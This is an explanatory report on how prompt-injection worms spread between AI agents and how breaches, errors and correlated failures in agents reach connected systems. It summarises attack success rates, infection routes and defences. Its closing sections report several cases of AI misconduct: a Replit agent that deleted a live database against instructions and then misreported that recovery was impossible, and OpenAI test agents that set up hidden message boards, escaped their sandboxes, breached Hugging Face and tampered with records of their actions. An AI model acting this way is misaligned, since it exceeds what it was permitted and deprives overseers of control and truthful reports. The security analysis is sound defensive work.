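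Where an agent saves the text also affects how often it spreads. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) paired agents and wiped their conversation history after each meeting, so that only files carried over. Infected agents that had saved the text in a file the framework adds to every prompt infected their next partner 55% of the time. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they failed to pass it on.

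### Three studies from 2024

Morris II, a worm by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi named after the 1988 Morris worm, targeted email assistants that search old messages for material when they write new ones. An assistant that found the malicious email copied its text into the outgoing message, which the recipient's assistant then stored. The text could spread further only if a later search retrieved that message.

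In Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, agents that worked together on a task passed the malicious text directly to one another. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. An altered image carried the attack, and agents kept it in memory and showed it to later partners. If every infected agent infects one new partner per round, the number of infected agents doubles each round, growing from one to over a million in 20 rounds. That speed requires agents that all have the same weakness and constantly talk to new partners, which few real agents do.

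None of the three studies attacked an agent product in everyday use. Researchers first tested a widely used agent framework in this way in 2026.

### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. An OpenClaw agent can run programs, manage files and join group chats. It reads a set of instruction files at the start of every session and can edit them, so the agent gives text added to those files the same authority as its owner's rules. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, but the researchers attacked only their own agents, on an isolated network where a relay program stood in for the chat services.

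In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent had up to three attempts to infect a clean one. It sent a link to a web page, recommended an add-on skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sent the malicious instructions directly in a message. The instructions told the clean agent to collect information about its machine, waste computing power or fetch further orders from the attacker. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent stored the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and passed the instructions on.

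| Model | Web page | Add-on skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

On the first attempt, the worm succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22% of trials and against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54%. Further attempts raised these rates to 40% and 78%. A model that usually refuses malicious instructions is therefore poor protection if other agents can keep sending them.

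In Zhang and colleagues' trials, success depended partly on what the text told the agent to do, although they conclude that it depended entirely on the route. When the text reached GLM-5 by direct message, the worm succeeded in 62% of trials if the task was to collect information but in only 16% if it was to fetch orders from the attacker. Some models evidently screened the content, but much less strictly when it came with a skill.

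In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and no agent ever removed the text from its instructions. They also ran 90 chains of infection, each limited to five hops, or transmissions from one agent to another. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages, and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages carry the text unchanged, but agents reword it when they write messages, and after several rewordings, orders had softened into suggestions. The chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the one most easily infected, so chains with other models would probably have been shorter.

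The researchers then tried a second framework, Hermes Agent, which checks new skills for dangerous content. It blocked the original worm every time. An adapted version got through and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for attacks through skills on OpenClaw with the same model. The weakness is therefore not limited to OpenClaw, but a framework's design can make an attack much harder.

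### Crossing from one platform to another

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested whether the same text could spread between different frameworks. They studied three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the makers worked on fixes, and connected the agents through services such as Slack and Telegram. They analysed the source code and found 31 places where an agent could save text that the framework would later feed back to the model.

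Starting from one message, the text spread three hops within each framework and three hops along a chain that crossed frameworks. Nobody had to adapt it or do anything after the first message. The frameworks wake their agents at regular intervals to check for unfinished work. An infected agent passed the text on when it woke, so the speed of spread depended largely on the time between checks.

Zha and Wang report that the attack succeeded 100% of the time with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but do not give the number of trials. Both are small models that were already old by May 2026. The study is good evidence that text can cross between platforms, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen or how current models would respond.

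### Documents that infect agents

Agents can infect one another without exchanging messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), researchers from Cambridge, Germany's CISPA and other institutions simulated workplaces and households in which each person had a private assistant, again running on OpenClaw. The assistants could not communicate with one another, but their users shared reports, code and other files.

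The researchers planted one malicious file in each of 36 such settings, which had 3 to 12 agents each. On average, the attacker's goal ended up in the memory of 38% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a brand of drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. In larger simulations with 30 agents and three malicious files, the text reached 60% to 100% of agents, and some chains were eight hops long.

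Most agents that read an infected file adopted the goal it contained, even with the most resistant model. The spread was slowed because agents often failed to copy the text into the files they wrote, so other agents encountered it less often. Just over half of infected agents did not infect any others. The most infectious fifth caused 69% of transmissions, largely because many other agents read their files. In one simulation, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through later files, to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an agent's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the agent could have read the document again.

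However, the attack used a server run by the attacker, which received files from infected agents and restored any text that had degraded. Without the server, the text lost more detail each time it passed to another agent. An owner could therefore remove an important part of the attack by restricting which outside addresses an agent can contact.

### How far defences lowered the rates

The easiest defence to add is a written warning in the agent's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three such warnings on four of their models. Without a warning, the worm succeeded 65% of the time. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and telling agents to treat outside content as information and never as instructions lowered it to 53%. A more specific warning not to change their own instruction files at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%, though the worm still succeeded half the time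 when delivered through skills. Agents often read both the warning and the worm's text in the same file and followed the worm's instructions, which were more concrete.

A warning worked much better for Papadopoulos and colleagues. A paragraph describing self-spreading ideas made their agents almost immune, and it still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts to defeat it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the self-spreading text. The two studies used different models, texts and routes of infection. The warnings also differed, as Papadopoulos and colleagues' described the danger itself, whereas those in *AgentWorm* mostly listed things to avoid. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, and until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on a warning alone.

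Technical restrictions gave clearer results. When Zhang and colleagues limited the programs that OpenClaw agents could run, the agents no longer carried out the worm's tasks, but the new agent still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% before. Such an agent spreads the worm without showing signs of infection. OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment that discards file changes at the end of a session, cut storage, execution and spread to zero. It presumably also discards changes the owner wanted to keep, which may be one reason people leave it off. None of the 82 readable configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical users.

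Zha and Wang propose a defense in which an agent's framework labels every file that outside text may have influenced. Before the model can read a labeled file, the framework must remove the agent's ability to take risky actions. After reading an outside message, for example, an agent would need approval to contact others or change its settings. They prove that no text can complete the cycle under these rules, provided that the framework controls every relevant action and never loses a label. The defense blocked every attack they had demonstrated on the one framework where they tried it, but they give no infection rates. They also say that it did not disrupt ordinary work, but they did not measure this, and an email agent that reads strangers' messages all day might need approval for most of its replies.

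A less disruptive option is to check text before an agent saves it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an ordinary language-model classifier to check whether a new memory contained instructions from someone other than the user. The classifier caught every infected memory from the paper's main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The attack was not designed to avoid this check, so an attacker who knew about it might evade it.

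### What slows spread outside the laboratory

Differences between models can stop an outbreak, but only if enough agents resist. Suppose each infected agent meets five others and infects 80% of those that run a susceptible model. If half of all agents are immune, each infected agent infects an average of 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2 others (R = 2), and the outbreak still grows. More than three-quarters would have to be immune to bring R below 1. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so an owner cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

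Attackers also have to find a text that works on the models they expect to encounter. *Share-Borne AI Virus* developed a separate text for each model and needed 4,002 test runs to find one that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. It abandoned the search for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. In its simulations, all agents used the same model, so the text did not have to work on several models at once.

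The number of contacts may limit spread even more. Zhang and colleagues projected how their worm would spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each met five others per round of interaction. Even if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents each round, 37% to 58% of all agents would be infected at any time, depending on the model. If each agent met only one other per round, the same clean-up would end the outbreak, assuming the worm's average success rate. The projection is not a forecast, because the researchers assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it.

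Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, made a similar estimate from published prompt injection rates. They found that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents ran the most resistant leading model in one benchmark. With ten readers, R exceeds 1 if the text infects more than 10% of them. But an agent fails an ordinary prompt injection test by obeying once, while a worm spreads only if the agent also stores the text and passes it on, so the real threshold is probably harder to reach.

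Most personal agents still rarely interact with strangers' agents. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler expects this to change in late 2026 or early 2027 as more people let AI read their email and texts. Miessler suspects that attackers are already compiling lists of targets and waiting for enough people to do so. There is no direct evidence that attackers are waiting, but each newly connected mailbox does give a worm another possible host.

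Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not get malicious instructions to spread well through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's own posts were too diluted by unrelated material to infect others. The researchers had moderate success with one model, but only after they added conventional malware.

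Rewording can also change what a text does without stopping its spread. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a text that promoted American dominance turned into a message about the computer system the agents were running on. It kept spreading, but its author would have gained nothing. Zha and Wang used other models to search for texts whose meaning survives summarising, and report that these lasted better than ordinary ones, again without giving rates. An attacker can therefore make summarising less of an obstacle with some effort.

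Requiring human approval before an agent changes its instructions or contacts someone new could interrupt the spread. Zhang and colleagues expect malicious instructions to spread more slowly in real group chats, partly because people may notice strange requests. But approvals take time, and the researchers cite one OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on them and went back to an older version. Agents that run on a schedule also work when nobody is watching.

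### No confirmed outbreak so far

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of malicious text spreading from agent to agent outside a laboratory or simulation. Moltbook was a likely place for this to happen. More than two million agents registered there within weeks of its launch, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026), though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number that interacted at its peak in the tens of thousands. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts in 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start self-spreading messages on the site, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

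Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which a hidden instruction lay dormant in a group of agents and later caused widespread destruction. This search was narrower than a search for worms, which can spread without lying dormant or destroying anything. OpenAI found that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels during its July incident, but no attacker had planted the messages.

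AI systems can also produce self-copying text without a person writing it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulations, an OpenAI system built to attack the company's own models produced text that agents copied into their emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such text. An attacker could run a similar search with an open-weight model, so a shortage of people who can write such text will not limit attacks for long.

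A small outbreak could go unreported, as with worms that break into machines. Antivirus software scans for malicious programs, but an infected agent may contain only a few extra sentences in a memory file that its owner never opens.

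## How a breach or an error in one agent reaches connected systems

An agent can damage other systems without infecting other agents. How far the damage can spread depends on what the agent's permissions let it change or instruct. An attacker who takes control of the agent or steals its credentials can use those permissions too.

### The reach of an office assistant

Suppose an architecture firm with 30 staff gives its office manager an AI assistant with access to mail, files, code and payments.

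| Permission | What the assistant can do directly | What this opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read and send messages as the office manager | Every account that lets the manager reset a password by email |
| Files | Read and change the shared drive | Passwords that staff saved in documents, and colleagues' assistants, which could pick up malicious text from the same files |
| Code | Edit the firm's website | The client portal on the same server, with plans for 200 buildings |
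| Payments | Pay bills of up to £2,000 and edit suppliers' bank details | Larger payments, which a person approves but which go to the edited account |

The firm chose the permissions in the first column, but it may never have listed the systems in the last column. To work out how far a breach or an error could spread, someone would have to check what each system contains or controls, then check whatever that turns up, until nothing new appears. For example, if builders download their drawings from the client portal, a changed plan could reach a building site.

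Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose the bookkeeper emails the office manager to confirm every change to a supplier's bank details. This stops a thief who has access only to the payment system. But if the assistant can use both the payment system and the manager's email, an attacker who controls it can change the details and then answer the bookkeeper's email.

An attacker would look for such combinations, but a mistake is more likely to stay within one system because the assistant has no reason to go further. Even then, the assistant could pay 40 bills twice before anyone noticed. The systems it can reach therefore set an upper limit on the damage, and most breaches and errors affect only some of them.

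### Stolen credentials

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials gains much of the agent's access without having to trick the model. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, a service where they kept customer records, so the tokens let the attackers copy those records. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

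Attackers can also use agents for this kind of theft. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several criminal groups it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a company that provides software over the internet and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work".

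Such a token proves that someone has already logged in, so until it expires, a thief who has it may not need a password or a second login step. The stolen sets averaged about 50 per organisation. As with the credentials in Google's six-hour campaign, the number that still worked is unknown.

The number of customers affected depended more on the provider's position than on the agents' skill, since anyone who broke into that provider could have reached about 200 organisations. In another case, a member of the collective took data from thousands of customers of a different provider, using Claude to help with reconnaissance and to build tools for copying data in bulk. That case affected far more organisations, but Anthropic does not describe the agents as doing nearly all the work in it.

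The agents probably contributed more by handling unfamiliar systems. Anthropic found that the criminals often did not understand a victim's systems and left the details to the AI. In one breach, the criminals went from a developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A skilled person might have done the same, but would have needed to know that cloud service well or spend time learning it.

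The collective also stole keys that companies use to pay for AI models. In a case separate from the theft of the 2,100 token sets, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and breached a French retail chain. The key's owner paid for the computing and appeared to be the source of the requests. A company that monitors its AI key only for unexpected costs might miss such misuse if its normal bill is large.

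Sometimes the agent hands over the credentials itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system then exposed the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker used the stolen keys to continue attacking that company and others, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Although the testing system's job was only to run tests, its keys gave it access to every service they could open.

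### Shared suppliers and add-ons

Developers usually build programs partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code they download from public collections such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package often depends on others, so installing one can bring in dozens more from people the developer has never heard of.

A package worm runs when a developer installs an infected package. It steals the credentials the developer uses to publish software and adds itself to the developer's own packages. Most people who install packages don't publish any. The worm can still steal from them, but it spreads only through the smaller group who maintain packages, and a single maintainer may have millions of users.

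Many developers now have an AI coding agent on their computer, with access to their code and credentials. On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited this by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that the malware looked for AI agents made by Anthropic, Google and Amazon and tried to use them to find secrets on the victim's computer. The malware did not spread to other packages by itself, as a worm does, but later worms also targeted AI tools.

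The attackers posted the stolen credentials in more than 1,400 public folders on GitHub, a site where developers store code, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* estimates from these folders that the attack affected about 1,400 developers. Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make public more than 5,500 private code collections belonging to over 400 users and organisations.

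It is unclear how much the AI agents contributed to these numbers. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) describes their use as an attempt, and the malware also ran a conventional search for credentials. Some agents may have refused or found nothing that the conventional search had missed. The figure of 1,400 counts victims of the malware, and the number whose AI agent helped the thieves could be much smaller.

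Later worms spread through AI tools or stole data from them. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, which steals developers' keys and spreads through AI coding assistants by connecting them to a fake add-on. On 8 October 2026, a worm in a package called Tensorlake looked for the settings of victims' Claude software and for cloud service credentials. Victims should normally cancel stolen credentials first. However, according to *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026), this worm deleted victims' personal files if they cancelled the stolen GitHub credentials before removing the worm.

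The largest of these outbreaks apparently needed no AI tools. ChainDrop began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over one maintainer's GitHub account. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that by the next day it had infected more than 430 packages, together installed two billion times a month. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count, perhaps because the number was still rising.

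Two billion installations a month is about 46,000 a minute, so even if every malicious version had been available for an hour and every installation had picked it up, there would have been about 2.8 million malicious installations. The number of victims was probably far lower, because many projects keep using a fixed older version and one company's automated systems may install the same package thousands of times. The exact number cannot be calculated from the monthly total.

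ChainDrop's infected packages also passed a check meant to catch tampering. They carried valid signatures because the attackers had released them through the maintainers' normal publishing system. A signature check confirms where a package came from but can't detect that a thief is using the account, so an AI agent that installs only signed packages would have accepted the infected packages too. The same problem applies to the add-on skills that agents download, which were the most successful route in the *AgentWorm* experiments.

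### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after reaching their target partly through an AI tool that belonged to the company. It could be the largest financial theft ever. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's account and gives the amount in Singapore dollars in its headline.

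The attack began in June, when a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. (A wallet holds the codes that authorise cryptocurrency transfers.) Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the developer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after a job interview with a fictitious company.

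On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one of those computers, using credentials stolen from the other developer. They removed more than 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes and then took bitcoin and other currencies. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

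Binance got about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets frozen and replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds, according to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

Binance said in an early statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence of a leak of the codes that authorise transfers, and that the attackers had apparently gained access to a service that could submit withdrawals. If so, they did not need to steal the codes, because the service could already use them. Any system that can act on many others carries this risk, whether or not it contains a language model.

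Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the victim's AI tool, not any AI the attackers had. The attackers otherwise relied on poisoned software, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which required an AI model. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but a less obvious one in playing down the attackers' use of AI.

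The timeline supports most of Segal's argument, since fake job interviews are a well-known North Korean method. But the attack on Nx had already used victims' AI tools 14 months earlier. Segal's narrower claim, that Binance is the first large incident of this kind on the public record, is true if size is measured by money lost. The tool in the Binance incident was also internal to the company, whereas the Nx attackers had looked for products that many developers use.

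It is harder to judge how much the tool mattered. According to the public accounts, it helped the attackers take over two computers, but the accounts don't describe how. If the tool could run commands on other people's computers, the attackers used its permissions, and the theft is a clear case of a hijacked agent. If it only answered questions, such as which computers the wallet developers used, the attackers might have found the answers in Binance's files instead. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that the theft would have failed without the tool.

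### Data loss without an attacker

Agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

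Replit apologised and began to separate developers' test databases from live ones. This limited the data the agent could affect without relying on the model to make fewer errors.

In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer, lost a product manager's files while trying to reorganise them. Its attempt to create a new folder failed, but the agent did not check and continued as though the folder existed. Because of how Windows handles moves to a nonexistent folder, this one mistake caused each file the agent moved to overwrite the one before.

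In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let its Kiro coding agent make changes to a system in December 2025, and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption in part of China to a service that customers use to track their costs. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

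Amazon has a point, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But in this case the agent decided to delete it. The outage required both a bad decision and the permission to carry it out, so preventing either would have prevented the outage.

These cases say little about how often agents lose live data, since companies that quietly restore a backup have no reason to announce it.

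### How small error rates add up

Even a reliable agent is likely to make a mistake eventually if its task is long enough. If each step has a chance p of an error and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% error rate, an agent has about a 39% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. Ten agents that each take 50 such steps have about a 99% chance of making at least one error between them.

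To keep the risk below 5% over 50 steps, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.1%. Catching errors can help as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of at least one unrepaired error over 50 steps falls to about 10%.

The formula gives the chance of an error but not its severity. Most errors are harmless, such as a failed search that the agent repeats. To estimate the risk of losing a database, an owner should therefore apply the formula only to the steps in which the agent could delete something, using the chance of a wrong deletion at each step.

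Steps in a real task are also rarely independent, because the agent builds on its earlier results. In an extreme case, an agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks at the start, gets all 50 steps of those tasks wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is still 1% per step. The chance of any error in a task is 1%, instead of 39% if errors were independent, but each failure consists of 50 wrong steps. The Gemini agent's failure was closer to this pattern than to a series of unrelated errors.

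### Why agents built on the same model fail together

Independence matters even more when one agent checks another. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of the serious flaws in a program. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of the flaws. If they run on the same model, they probably tend to miss the same flaws. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, and 10% of the flaws still go undetected.

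Attackers stole more than $100 million from users of Coldcard, a bitcoin wallet, by exploiting a flaw in the way parts of its software worked together. The maker, Coinkite, had used AI tools to review the software, but they missed the flaw. This account comes from OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents. The AI did not necessarily create the flaw, and human reviewers might have missed it too. But another review by the same model would have been less useful than one by someone likely to make different mistakes.

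Shared errors can also cause many organisations to lose data on the same day. If 100 companies each have an agent with a 1% chance of deleting important data on a given day, an average of one company loses data per day, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that five or more companies lose data on the same day is about 0.3%. If all 100 agents make the same mistakes at the same time, then on average no company loses data on 99 days out of 100, and every company does on the other day. The companies may then all need the same repair service or insurer at once.

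Real agents fall between these extremes. Wang and Saxena cite research in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A common formula values n equally correlated forecasters at n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a ρ of about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be worth less than 1.5 independent ones.

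Using models from different companies can reduce the problem but not remove it, because the companies train their models on much of the same text. To test this, Wang and Saxena showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash several hoaxes that had moved real markets, and had each model decide what to do with shares it held. All three sold every time they were shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

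The models responded differently to a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon and a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases, while Luna almost always kept its shares, usually because the news was unconfirmed. A mixture of models would therefore have helped with these two hoaxes but not with the press release.

Gemini's decision also depended on whether it recognised the hoax. The original 2013 Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama. When the test used his name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and often identified the tweet as the old hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Testing agents on famous incidents can therefore make them look more careful than they would be in a new one.

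### Trading agents that react to one another

Harm can spread between agents that never exchange messages, because each can change something the others react to, such as the price in a market. Wang and Saxena first measured how each model responded to changes in a company's share price and to a fake headline about an investigation into that company. They then used these measurements to simulate up to 800 trading agents, each holding 300 shares and making a decision every four minutes.

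The simulated company's true value stayed at $100 a share, so any lower price was a mistake that other traders would eventually correct. In one test, a large investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes for ordinary reasons. Without AI agents, the price fell by 2.6%. With 300 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it fell by at least 5% in 94% of runs. The researchers count a fall of that size as a flash crash.

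After the initial fall, some agents held shares worth less than they had paid for them. DeepSeek tended to sell in this situation, and when it sold, it usually sold everything. These sales lowered the price further. That put more agents at a loss, and they sold too. In a larger shock, modelled on the US flash crash of 2010, 400 such agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Their investors ended up 6.9% worse off than if the agents had kept the shares.

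Nobody had attacked or deceived these agents, and each correctly observed that the price was falling. Selling can be a reasonable response to a falling price if the company is in trouble, but here the price was falling largely because other agents were also selling. An investigator who examined any one agent might find nothing wrong.

The result depended on the model. Agents that behaved like Luna did not trade on price changes alone and had no effect on either shock. Those that behaved like Gemini sometimes bought after a price fall, so it took 800 of them to cause a flash crash in 92% of the runs with the large investor.

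A fake headline affected all three. With 300 or more agents, it caused a flash crash in every run, whichever model they followed. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, as many as the large investor sold, but they lowered the price by almost 10%, compared with 2.6% for the investor. The price fell further because the agents sold within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy. An attacker who had bet on a fall could profit from such a headline without taking control of any agent.

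Wang and Saxena also tested limits imposed outside the model. When a rule froze all new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, the agents no longer worsened either of the shocks that began without a headline. Stopping an agent from trading once it had lost 3% worked almost as well. But stop-loss orders, which investors commonly use to sell automatically after a fall, made the shocks far worse. With many agents using them together, each automatic sale set off others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

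The trading pause used on US exchanges did not help against the fake headline, because it never started in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The pause starts when a price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

Crashes are easier to produce in the simulation than they would be in a large company's shares, because it represents a thinly traded stock and hundreds of agents hold the same number of shares and follow the same model. The researchers also estimated the agents' response to each situation from only nine answers. When they allowed for this uncertainty, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the large investor's sale into a flash crash ranged from 40% to 100%. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though the small sample made less difference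 to the fake headline's effect.

The trading company Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, so a few hundred real agents could easily hold the same small stock. Faster models would not necessarily make these agents safer. When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, they reacted to one another sooner, and the fall in the test based on 2010 deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%.

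## Intrusions by AI agents that no one ordered

The Replit and Kiro agents destroyed data and systems that they already had access to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task. They were being tested on ExploitGym, in which agents have to exploit flaws in test copies of software. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to try to get a better score, and no person had chosen the target or approved the attack.

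### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, where each agent normally works alone. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could download software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to the spring, when agents began leaving one another messages through this service.

The first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and asked other agents to upload it. The next day, agents that found such messages began adding their own. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet, partly by using information from these messages. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, but the activity continued into June.

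On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Investigators then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The managers in charge of the response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although other staff had seen it weeks earlier. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

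The models retained what they had learned even after the messages were erased. OpenAI had trained one internal research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. On 8 July, agents running on that model set up a new message board.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know about the new board comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. They report that the main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

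By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

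On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, and that afternoon one of them ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from access to one server to administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that work together). In total, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and took some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging service. During the incident, agents escaped from their isolated test environments, and some tampered with the records of their own actions.

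Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The company had used AI to detect the attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It did not raise the possibility that nobody had intended the attack. A victim sees only what the agents do, so it may be unable to tell an accidental intrusion from a deliberate one.

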